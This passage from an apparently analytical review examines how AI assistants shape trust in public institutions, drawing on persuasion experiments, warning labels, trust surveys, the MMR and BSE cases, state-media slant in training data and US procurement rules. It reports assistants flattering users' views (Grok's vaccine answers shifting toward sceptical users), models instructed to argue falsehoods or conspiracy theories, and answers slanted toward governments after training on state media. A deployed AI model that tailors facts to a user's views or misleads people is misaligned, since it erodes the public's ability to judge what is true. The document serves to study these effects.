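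In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates, according to Nature Asia. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". If assistants make similarly uneven errors when discussing public bodies, those errors could damage trust more in the institutions that one party criticises than in those the other criticises.

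### Warnings before the conversation

Researchers have also tried to protect users with warnings that make them more wary of the assistant. They can't judge whether a warning improves calibration without knowing whether it stops the assistant from persuading users of false claims, true claims or both.

#### A warning of political bias

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warning people that an AI is politically biased makes it less able to persuade them of true claims. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed not to fabricate evidence, tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data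 favoured the political party they opposed. A stronger version of this warning added true but selective facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, and a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, a drop 28% smaller than without a warning. Among people who had strongly agreed with the mistaken belief, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who read the stronger warning were still paying attention, since they wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

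Because the experiment did not include false persuasion, it shows that a warning can make an accurate assistant less useful, but not whether the same warning would protect people from an inaccurate one. The finding matters for public bodies because politicians already call AI systems biased. If an assistant corrects a politician's claims, the politician could weaken the correction by persuading supporters that the assistant favors the other side. Most of the correction's effect would probably remain, as it did in the experiment.

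#### A short lesson in AI literacy

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The warning did not mention party. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Telling people which side the model would take as well made no significant difference. Trust in AI fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

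The researchers chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, so moving towards the model's position was neither right nor wrong. The warning may have made people more discerning about what they read, or more resistant to all of it. Its effect did not vary significantly by topic or between factual and emotional appeals. General resistance would produce this pattern, but the individual estimates were too imprecise to rule out real differences. The small change in trust in AI does not show which explanation is right, because people can discount one conversation without changing their general opinion of AI.

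A broad warning had almost no effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. An earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), explains that the warning told people AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. That describes an accidental flaw, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning described deliberate manipulation. People may guard against deliberate manipulation more than against ordinary error. The topics also differed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment corrected factual beliefs and Orchinik and Rand's changed opinions on contested issues.

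#### When a general warning does harm

If a warning halves true and false persuasion alike, its value depends on how often assistants mislead people. In the second study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, the standard model lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 12.9 points or raised it by 11.9. Suppose that the theories are all false and that a share q of conversations argue against them. The average movement towards the truth is:

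12.9q − 11.9(1 − q)

People move towards the truth on average when more than 48% of conversations argue against the theories. If 90% do, the average movement is 10.4 points towards the truth, and a warning that halves all persuasion reduces this to 5.2. If only 20% do, people move 6.9 points away from the truth, and the warning reduces this to 3.5. A general warning is most useful for assistants that often mislead people, and it does more harm than good for those that are usually right. The calculation treats a point of movement in either direction as equally important, which may be wrong if a false belief could lead someone to refuse a vaccine.

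Telling the model to be accurate avoids much of this trade-off because it changes the model's claims instead of the user's willingness to believe them. But only people who control the assistant's instructions can rely on this, and someone who wants to mislead people will leave that instruction out.

### When nobody tells the assistant to persuade

In almost all these experiments, researchers told a model which side to take. When people ask an assistant about a conspiracy theory at home, usually neither they nor the developer has told it which side to take.

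Information alone can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and this is the finding most likely to apply to everyday use of AI assistants. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell as much when the model was told to inform people as when it was told to persuade them, and a single reply had most of the effect of a conversation. An ordinary answer to "Did NASA fake the Moon landings?" might therefore reduce belief if it gives good evidence. The model in the experiment had an advantage, though, because participants had written down their theory and their reasons for believing it. A user who asks a one-line question will probably get a more general answer.

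The size of the effects is less likely to carry over. Participants were paid to spend several minutes reading arguments against their own view. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding political conversations outside a survey. People who deeply distrust an institution may never ask an assistant about it, or may choose one they expect to agree with them.

The experiments in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories show that the standard version would do so when told to, not that ordinary assistants do so unprompted. Newer models may respond differently to the same instructions. A company or campaign could build a chatbot with such instructions, and users could ask for a one-sided case themselves. Sycophancy could have a similar but weaker effect without any instruction. Timoneda found that Grok's answers about vaccines were further from the scientific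 consensus when the user had expressed sceptical views, but he did not measure whether such answers change what people believe.

People can also stop believing a conspiracy theory without gaining trust in the institution it accuses. Before November 2025, an assistant that explained why vaccines do not cause autism would have agreed with the CDC, and a parent who accepted the explanation had a reason to trust the agency more. An assistant that gives the same explanation now contradicts the CDC's web page. A parent who finds the explanation convincing should become less suspicious of vaccines and more suspicious of that page. Researchers who counted any loss of trust in the CDC as harm would count this well-founded change against the assistant.

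## Trust in the assistant and its effect on trust in institutions

A parent who believes an assistant over the CDC's web page on vaccines and autism trusts the assistant more than the agency, at least on that question. More often the two agree, since assistants frequently repeat what public bodies publish. When they agree, trust in the assistant and trust in the institution may affect each other, or people may stop consulting the institution.

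### Three possible links

How much people trust an institution might affect how much they trust an assistant that cites it. Someone who trusts BLS might find an answer about rents more believable because it names BLS, while someone who distrusts BLS might find it less believable.

Trust might also pass from the assistant to an institution it endorses. A person whose assistant has been right about recipes and tax forms might come to trust an agency because the assistant treats the agency's figures as reliable.

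The assistant might also replace the institution as the source people consult. Someone who used to look up inflation on the BLS website might ask an assistant instead and trust BLS as much as ever. The switch could still matter, because they will miss the agency's note about the October rent data it didn't collect unless the assistant passes it on, and so lose some of the evidence they need to judge how much to trust the agency.

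All three could happen at once, but different experiments would detect them.

| Possible link | What researchers could vary at random | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Institution to assistant | Whether an answer names the agency behind a figure | Naming the agency raises trust in the answer among people who trust the agency and lowers it among people who don't |
| Assistant to institution | Whether the assistant is right about unrelated matters before it endorses the agency | People trust the agency more after the assistant has been right |
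| Replacement | Whether people get free access to an assistant | Visits to official websites fall, whatever happens to trust |

### How much people trust assistants

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 adults how much they trusted six sources of information (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026). Each person rated the sources on two of six topics, so each topic had about 640 respondents.

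| Topic | Trust AI chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

On every topic, people trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts or online search. They also trusted friends and family more than chatbots, except on climate change. The figure for elections is about three standard errors below the figure for public services, so the difference is probably real.

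These percentages are probably too high for the UK. The participants came from an online survey panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. People who used chatbots at least weekly had 3.3 to 4.5 times the odds of trusting them. These weekly users made up about 68% of the panel but 35% of the Ipsos sample. If trust differs only by how often people use chatbots, adjusting for this lowers the figure for public services from 71% to roughly 62%.

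The survey had no questions about trust in particular public bodies, so it can't show whether people trust an assistant more than an institution such as the health service. The results do suggest how an assistant could replace a public body as a source. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but find harder to reach.

Some of the trust people express in "search" may now be trust in AI, because they may not have to choose between the two. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in autumn 2024. Google put an AI-written answer on the results page for 49% of queries phrased as questions, but for only 4% of searches for a particular website. A person who searched for the Bureau of Labor Statistics site would usually have got ordinary links, while a person who asked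 how fast prices were rising might well have got an AI answer first.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) comes closer to measuring the link from trust in institutions to trust in assistants. It surveyed 405 Chinese users between February and April 2025, all of whom had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. Respondents rated the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT on competence and reliability, and on emotional trust, such as willingness to share their feelings. The measure of institutional trust covered only the government's handling of AI, with statements such as "Government officials responsible for AI governance are trustworthy".

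The table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average for institutional trust. All ratings are on a five-point scale.

| | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, competence | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT, competence | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek, emotional trust | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT, emotional trust | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |

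As Huang and colleagues expected, people who trusted the government more also trusted DeepSeek more. They also trusted ChatGPT more, although China restricts access to it and the government has no reason to vouch for it. For competence, the difference was about half as large for ChatGPT as for DeepSeek. This may be because some people are more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with survey statements. The extra difference for DeepSeek is better evidence of a link with the government, because the same people rated both products.

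Even that extra difference does not show which came first. Trust in the government may have led people to trust a Chinese product, or people impressed by DeepSeek, which had become famous only weeks before the survey began, may have given the government credit for it. One survey statement was that the government can mobilise resources to address the challenges of AI development, and DeepSeek's success would be a good reason to agree. National pride could also have raised both. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help to show which came first but, as with the German panel on social media, could not rule out a third cause.

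### Whether people notice that an assistant is wrong

If trust does pass from assistants to institutions, it matters whether people know how reliable their assistant is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this from experience. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those again. In the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. In the fifth, every adviser disagreed with the participant. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The instructions allowed the models to make false statements.

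The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. "Feedback" means participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
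| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, participants relied on the helpful adviser more than the unhelpful one. In the second, participants received no feedback, and an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

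The third experiment is the strongest test, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. They also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Again, the adviser's helpfulness made a large difference when participants got feedback. Without feedback, the unhelpful adviser led by ten points, a gap that could have been chance. Another 217 students saw only a one-line answer with no argument. With feedback, 25% followed the helpful adviser and 6% the unhelpful one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

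The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants relied more on an AI with a good record than on one with a mixed record. A human adviser's record made no significant difference, perhaps because human advisers who had been given the right answer often couldn't explain it. In the first conversation, 83% of participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. Reliance on the AI did not rise significantly after a perfect record, but it fell after a mixed one. People seem to assume that an AI is reliable until they learn otherwise.

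Feedback improved calibration, but only to the adviser's record. In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong in the last conversation, and 67% of people whose adviser had previously been helpful gave up a correct answer that they had typically been about 95% sure of. The same problem arises when an institution that is nearly always right makes a mistake.

Knowing the subject gave participants some protection against false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that AI advisers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the participant was 90% confident to begin with, but only about one point more persuasive if the participant was 50% confident. This protection may be weaker on questions such as how much rents rose last year, because few people have a confident view of the answer.

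The experiments also show that people's stated trust can differ from their reliance. In the second experiment, participants thought the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, yet they followed all three equally. Conversely, the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested nearly halved persuasion but hardly changed stated trust in AI. Surveys like the British one may therefore be a poor guide to what people do with an assistant's answers.

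The experiments tested an extreme case, in which some assistants were instructed to mislead people and were wrong every time, unlike ordinary assistants. If people without feedback can't tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right, they are unlikely to notice the difference between one that is right 85% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time.

#### Why official claims rarely come with feedback

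According to Jones and colleagues, people seldom get such clear feedback because they usually ask about things they don't know, the outcome may come late or have several causes, and some political questions never get a decisive answer.

Most official claims are hard for the people who hear them to check. Someone who hears that rents rose by 2.56% will never see the true national figure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced its large revision to the March 2025 job count in September, when few people would have remembered what an assistant told them in spring. A parent whose vaccinated child stays healthy can't tell whether the child would otherwise have caught measles. The correction may also come from the institution itself, and a person who distrusts BLS has little reason to accept its revised figure as correct.

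People can't check an assistant's answers about vaccines or statistics, but they can check its answers about voting logistics, since a voter who goes to the wrong polling place finds out the same day. They also get quick feedback when they ask for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula, and the trust they develop from those answers may carry over to the ones they can't check.

An experiment like this could also test whether trust passes from an assistant to an institution. After four conversations with feedback, the adviser could endorse a little-known agency instead of arguing about a fifth question. If people with the helpful adviser then trusted the agency more than people with the unhelpful one did, trust would have passed from the adviser to the agency.

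### Links, fact-checks and warnings

People who can't check an answer may judge it by its links, the politics of its sources or a warning beside it. Experiments on these cues have mostly measured whether trust rises or falls, which is easier than showing that trust better matches the accuracy of the answers.

#### Reference links

In an experiment in spring 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans Google's AI answers to nine queries, including how often adults need vaccines and how governments fight inflation. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. For some answers, the researchers replaced a working link with a broken, irrelevant or invented one, which made no detectable difference to trust. The links therefore raised trust without helping participants match their trust to how well an answer was supported.

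The test was mild because the researchers changed only one link in each of seven answers. In the other two, including the one about vaccines, Google's own links were already faulty. Participants could notice a bad link only if they clicked on it. The wording of the answers also stayed the same, so a bad link made an answer less well supported but no less accurate. Still, most users probably don't check links either, and they could trust an answer because it appears to cite an official page, even if the agency never made the claim.

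Li and Aral also coloured statements green when search results supported them and orange when the evidence was conflicting or absent. Trust in the answer fell by 0.16 points on average, and it was lower with orange alone than with both colours. Better calibration would mean trusting the green statements more than the orange ones, but participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment can't show whether they did. The drop does suggest that an assistant might lose some trust by being open about the weakness of the March rent figure.

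#### Fact-checks from left and right

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) measured accuracy as well as trust. In it, 705 Americans rated political headlines, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. One chatbot took a left-wing perspective and searched outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones, while the other took a right-wing perspective and searched outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Both also cited fact-checking sites where possible. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and chose one in the second. The table shows the average change in trust on a five-point scale, with the first study's result listed first.

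| | Chatbot's verdict was "true" | Chatbot's verdict was "false" |
|---|---|---|
| True headline | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 |
| False headline | +0.45, +0.27 | −0.78, −0.85 |

The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and the type of headline, so people's trust matched the headlines' accuracy better overall. Most of this improvement came from the chatbots' accuracy, because wrong verdicts also changed people's trust. People showed some judgement of their own, since a verdict of "true" raised trust at least twice as much when the headline was true. But a verdict of "false" lowered trust in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. These comparisons are rough because trust in true headlines had further to fall, and the headlines the chatbots mislabelled may have been unusually hard. The design also had no group that rated the headlines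 twice without a chatbot.

Participants followed verdicts from chatbots on the opposing political side nearly as much as from those on their own, even though most could see which way each chatbot leaned and its sources carried blue or red badges. The main exception was in the first study, where a true headline that was unwelcome to the participant gained less trust if the chatbot also seemed politically distant. If trust passed strongly from sources to the assistants that cite them, the chatbots' politics should have mattered more. However, the fact-checking sites may have reassured people, and trust in a news outlet may work differently from trust in a public body.

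Given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-wing chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-wing one. People may therefore choose an assistant for its politics even if this hardly affects whether they believe it.

#### Warnings about AI error

A warning that appears on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad ones. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested the effect of labelling an article as written by ChatGPT. Readers thought labelled content was less accurate, but the label had little other effect.

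Detailed warnings lower trust in AI more than a general disclaimer does. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults the same five conversations in which an assistant answered health questions. One group saw only the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards that described particular risks and gave examples of bad answers. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 on a five-point scale in the first group and 2.73 among those who read the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about AI in general.

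The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference. Confidence would have been a weak measure of calibration anyway, and the researchers did not test whether people accepted good answers and rejected bad ones. The data therefore show only that trust changed, not whether it became better calibrated. The change may have been useful for some people, because without the cards those who understood AI least tended to trust it most, and the cards narrowed that gap. But nobody can tell how much trust the answers deserved without knowing how accurate they were. Like the political-bias warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, the cards could lead people to dismiss accurate answers.

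For medical questions, the cards also strengthened people's preference for ordinary search over AI. Warnings might therefore make assistants slower to replace institutions, though ordinary search can lead to Reddit as easily as to a health agency.

### What voters learned from chatbots

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the answers that people saw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, studied something closer to ordinary use. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to look for information relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

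The institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, researched two of those topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Their belief in true claims rose and their belief in false claims fell, especially on the topics they had researched. The improvement was almost the same for chatbots and search engines on all four topics, even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

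People therefore became more discerning. This fits the experiments by Jones and by He, in which people largely believed what the assistant told them. If its answers are mostly accurate, people learn from it even though they are poor at spotting its mistakes.

For these topics, using a chatbot instead of a search engine did not leave people less informed, at least after one short session. The institute's summary gives no results for trust in public bodies or for visits to official websites, so participants may have learned more about vaccines without changing their opinion of the health authorities. The trials also covered one country and a handful of models, and the institute recommends tracking the effects over a longer period.

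### A long trial of everyday use

None of these studies followed people's everyday use of an assistant for months while measuring both institutional trust and discernment. The election and vaccine experiments measured trust, but they used material that researchers had prepared. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) had people in the United States and India talk with a chatbot about issues on which governments publish statistics, such as crime, air quality and unemployment, but it mainly measured political knowledge and people's confidence in their own understanding.

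The year-long trial suggested earlier could fill this gap. Researchers would offer a random half of the participants a free subscription to a leading assistant, with a weekly reminder to ask it about something in the news. The other half would get a subscription of equal value to something unrelated, such as a language course. Every three months, all participants would rate their trust in several agencies, topic by topic, and judge a new set of official statements, including some that were actually wrong. With participants' permission, the researchers would also record visits to official websites to see whether the assistant was replacing those visits.

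The main difficulty is that many people in the comparison group would use an assistant anyway. Suppose the free subscription changes how 30% of people use one, and this alters their trust by 0.10 standard deviations. The average difference between the groups would then be only 0.03 standard deviations. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting it would take about 17,400 people per group, or 8,900 after adjusting for trust at the start of the trial.

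An AI company could test this with far fewer people by giving its existing users different versions of the same assistant. One version might state official figures flatly, while another explained the evidence and any known problems. If the difference between versions changed trust by 0.10 standard deviations, about 800 people per version would be enough to detect the change. Varying whether the assistant named the agency would also help show whether trust passes from the institution to the assistant. Li and Aral doubt that search companies would publish the results of experiments on their own products, and AI companies have similar reasons to keep theirs private. Outside researchers would need the company to agree in advance to let them publish the results, whatever they were.

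## The costs of reflexive deference and reflexive scepticism

People can't wait for a year-long trial before deciding whether to believe an official statement. They can make a mistake by believing a false statement or rejecting a true one, and the best policy depends on how common and how harmful each mistake is.

### When to accept an official statement

Suppose an official statement is true with probability r. Let D be the cost of believing a false statement and S the cost of rejecting a true one. Someone who accepts the statement has an expected cost of (1 − r)D, and someone who rejects it has an expected cost of rS. Accepting is better when:

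r > D / (D + S)

If believing a false statement is as harmful as rejecting a true one, a person should accept any statement that is more likely to be true than false. If believing a false statement is nine times as harmful, they should accept a statement only if they are more than 90% sure of it.

With an assistant, people can follow a third policy of accepting only the statements that pass the assistant's check. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of true statements and rejects 80% of false ones, and that D and S both equal 1. The table shows how often each policy leads to a mistake.

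| Policy | Agency right 95% of the time | Agency right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 5% | 45% |
| Follow the assistant's check | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Always reject | 95% | 55% |

For the first agency, the assistant wrongly rejects a tenth of the true statements (9.5% of all statements) and accepts a fifth of the false ones (1% of all statements). Accepting every statement would be more accurate, even though this assistant is a good checker, with a d′ of about 2.1 compared with 1.68 for the best group in the earlier worked example. Because the agency makes so few errors, a statement the assistant objects to still has a 70% chance of being true. For the second agency, the chance is only 13%.

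Suppose believing a false statement is as bad as rejecting a true one. If the agency is right less than 89% of the time, following this checker is then better than always accepting the agency's statements. Even for the agency that is right 95% of the time, following the checker is better if believing a false statement is more than about 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

A better assistant would also take the agency's record into account. Suppose it had the same d′ but contradicted the first agency only when it had strong evidence. If the evidence follows the bell curves of signal detection theory, an assistant using the best cut-off would reject 0.7% of the true statements and catch 37% of the false ones. Its users would be wrong 3.8% of the time, less often than people who always accept. So an assistant should need stronger evidence to contradict an agency with a good record than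 one with a poor record. This isn't reflexive deference, because the assistant would defer less if the agency's record got worse.

Nobody knows r exactly, and it varies within an agency. For example, BLS's final job counts are more reliable than its first estimates. The calculation also assumes that the assistant can spot the agency's errors. An assistant that learned about a subject mainly from the agency's own publications would probably repeat many of those errors and catch far fewer than 80% of them.

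### The case for deference

The usual argument for deferring to an agency is expertise. As Hardwig argued, laypeople often cannot assess an expert's evidence themselves. An assistant can read the published studies, but it usually can't see the individual survey returns or medical records that an agency's staff work from. Courts and legislatures can also make an agency explain and correct its decisions, whereas a user who gets bad advice from an assistant may never learn why.

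In an emergency, people may do better if they all follow the same instructions, even imperfect ones. If officials send everyone out of a town by one road during a wildfire, an assistant might correctly tell drivers that another road is shorter. Drivers who took that road could block the fire engines coming in.

Assistants may also contradict an agency for bad reasons. In the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, showing a model the same social media post twice was enough to reverse its preference for a government source.

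The British scare over the MMR vaccine shows how much harm unwarranted doubt can do. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Health officials were right to continue recommending the vaccine, and the journal later retracted the paper.

By then many parents had refused the vaccine. Great Yorkshire Radio reports that uptake among two-year-olds in England fell from 91.8% in 1995/96 to 79.9% in 2003/04. The first figure predates Wakefield's paper, so the paper may not explain the whole fall. *How the MMR scare led to the return of measles* (Deer, 2009) reports that the United Kingdom had 56 measles cases in 1998 and 1,348 in 2008. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA, 2016) gives the same figure for 2008.

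The harm continued long after the scare. England had 1,920 measles cases in 2012, mostly among teenagers. The agency's report *Evaluating the impact of national and regional measles catch-up activity* (2024) attributes that outbreak to the very low vaccine uptake of the early 2000s. Whitaker, a doctor writing in the *New Statesman*, dates the recovery in uptake to 2014.

Many of these parents had heard about a paper in a leading medical journal, so their scepticism was not reflexive. An assistant that searched the web in 1998 would have found the same paper, along with many news stories repeating its claim. It would have helped parents only if it had pointed out that a study of 12 children could prove very little.

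A sceptic could reply that even though officials were right about MMR, parents didn't necessarily have good reason to believe them. Two years before the paper appeared, the British government had abandoned its assurance that beef was safe. A parent who remembered this had some reason to lower their estimate of r for official health advice. But it was a weak reason to doubt the advice on MMR, because the evidence on vaccines was much better than the evidence on beef had been.

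### The case for scepticism

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s. For years, ministers told the public that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people. The new disease has since killed more than 170 people in the UK.

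The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk to people from BSE was remote. In a parliamentary debate on the report, one MP said that policy had sometimes lagged behind the science and that the official line had not recognised that other views might be valid (Hansard, 2001). The public had therefore heard a false assurance from people who mostly believed it. Honest officials may be especially slow to notice they are wrong when they fear causing panic.

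Officials may also be honest but lack control over what their agency publishes, as happened with the CDC's page on vaccines and autism. And scepticism can make agencies more reliable. If people believed every official statement, how careful an agency was would not affect how much they trusted it. If people instead follow O'Neill's advice to trust only the trustworthy, agencies have a reason to be trustworthy.

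Avoiding beef was a fairly small sacrifice, while eating it could be fatal if the assurance was false. Under the decision model, someone who judged D to be 50 times S should have accepted the assurance only if they were more than 98% sure it was true. They could have thought the government was probably right and still given up beef. The same reasoning doesn't justify refusing the MMR vaccine, because refusal exposes the child, and other people's children, to measles.

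The official mistake about BSE is much easier to see in hindsight, and this is the best reply to the sceptic. Sheep in Britain had carried a similar disease, scrapie, for more than two centuries without any known harm to people, so officials had some basis for believing that the risk was remote. A person who doubted every official health assurance in the 1990s would have been right to doubt that beef was safe, but wrong to doubt that the MMR vaccine was. To judge both correctly, they needed evidence that distinguished the two cases.

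Even without knowing which side was right about beef, an assistant could have pointed out that "the risk is remote" and "beef is safe" are different claims, and that scientists did not yet have the evidence for the second. People could then have decided whether a small, uncertain risk was worth taking.

### What scale adds

When many people rely on one assistant, a single mistake can affect all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 families each ask a different doctor the same question, and each doctor independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. About 50 families will get bad advice, and almost certainly no more than 80. If all 1,000 instead ask one assistant that has the same 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer, the average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that everyone does.

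For vaccination, a mistake that an AI assistant repeats to many users is more dangerous than different mistakes made by 1,000 doctors. The World Health Organization's target for MMR coverage is 95%, because measles spreads easily through a community with too many unvaccinated people. Scattered refusals might leave coverage close to the target, while a single widely shared mistake could push it far below. However, the developer can correct the assistant's mistake for everyone at once, which nobody can do for 1,000 doctors.

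Governments also have a reason to influence assistants because they reach so many people. If assistants automatically accept official pages, a politician who controls one page can change what millions of people hear without convincing scientists or journalists. Deferring to an agency may have been sensible given its past record, but if everyone defers, politicians gain more by interfering with the agency, which may make it less reliable.

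#### State media in the training data

A government can affect assistants without changing official pages or contacting a developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, for text that overlapped with Chinese state media. They used government-scripted newspaper articles and articles from an official app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, shared long passages with these articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions.

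To see whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave the open-weight model Llama 2 extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Extra training on ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect.

Commercial models show signs of the same influence. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. In an audit of 37 countries, models also tended to answer more favourably to governments of countries with little press freedom when asked in the country's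 own language than in English.

The 37-country result is a correlation, and developers don't disclose enough about their training data to establish the cause. A more favourable answer is not necessarily less accurate. Fortune (2026) notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models, and Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been unintentional. The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the problem may persist. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that newer models can complete phrases from Chinese state media at substantially higher rates.

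The researchers found similar patterns in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a user who checks one assistant against another may find the same slant in both. For users, this overlap matters as much as the size of the slant.

### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also put pressure on developers directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order whose stated aim is to stop federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, which was a real failure of accuracy.

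Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that models do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers do not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

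The first principle is close to what good calibration requires, but the second may conflict with it. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a harmful ideology and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. Researchers can study parts of these subjects, for instance by testing whether employers respond differently to job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A model that accurately reported the results could satisfy the first principle and still look ideological to an official applying the second.

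The order applies only to federal purchases, and Trump writes in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. The order could still affect ordinary users, since a developer may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model than to maintain a separate one for the government.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the White House budget director, explains how agencies should check compliance. Agencies must ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which describe a model's training and test results. They may also ask for the instructions a model receives, the results of bias tests and features that make it cite its sources. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny.

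Officials have since softened some of the wording. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, issued a contract clause that became mandatory for new contracts in October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the agency dropped a ban on building partisan or ideological judgements into models. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy first. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon issued its own contract templates the same month, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory there too.

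*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes critics' reactions to the GSA clause. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could label anything they dislike "ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the clause still gives officials some room to coerce vendors, though less than earlier drafts did.

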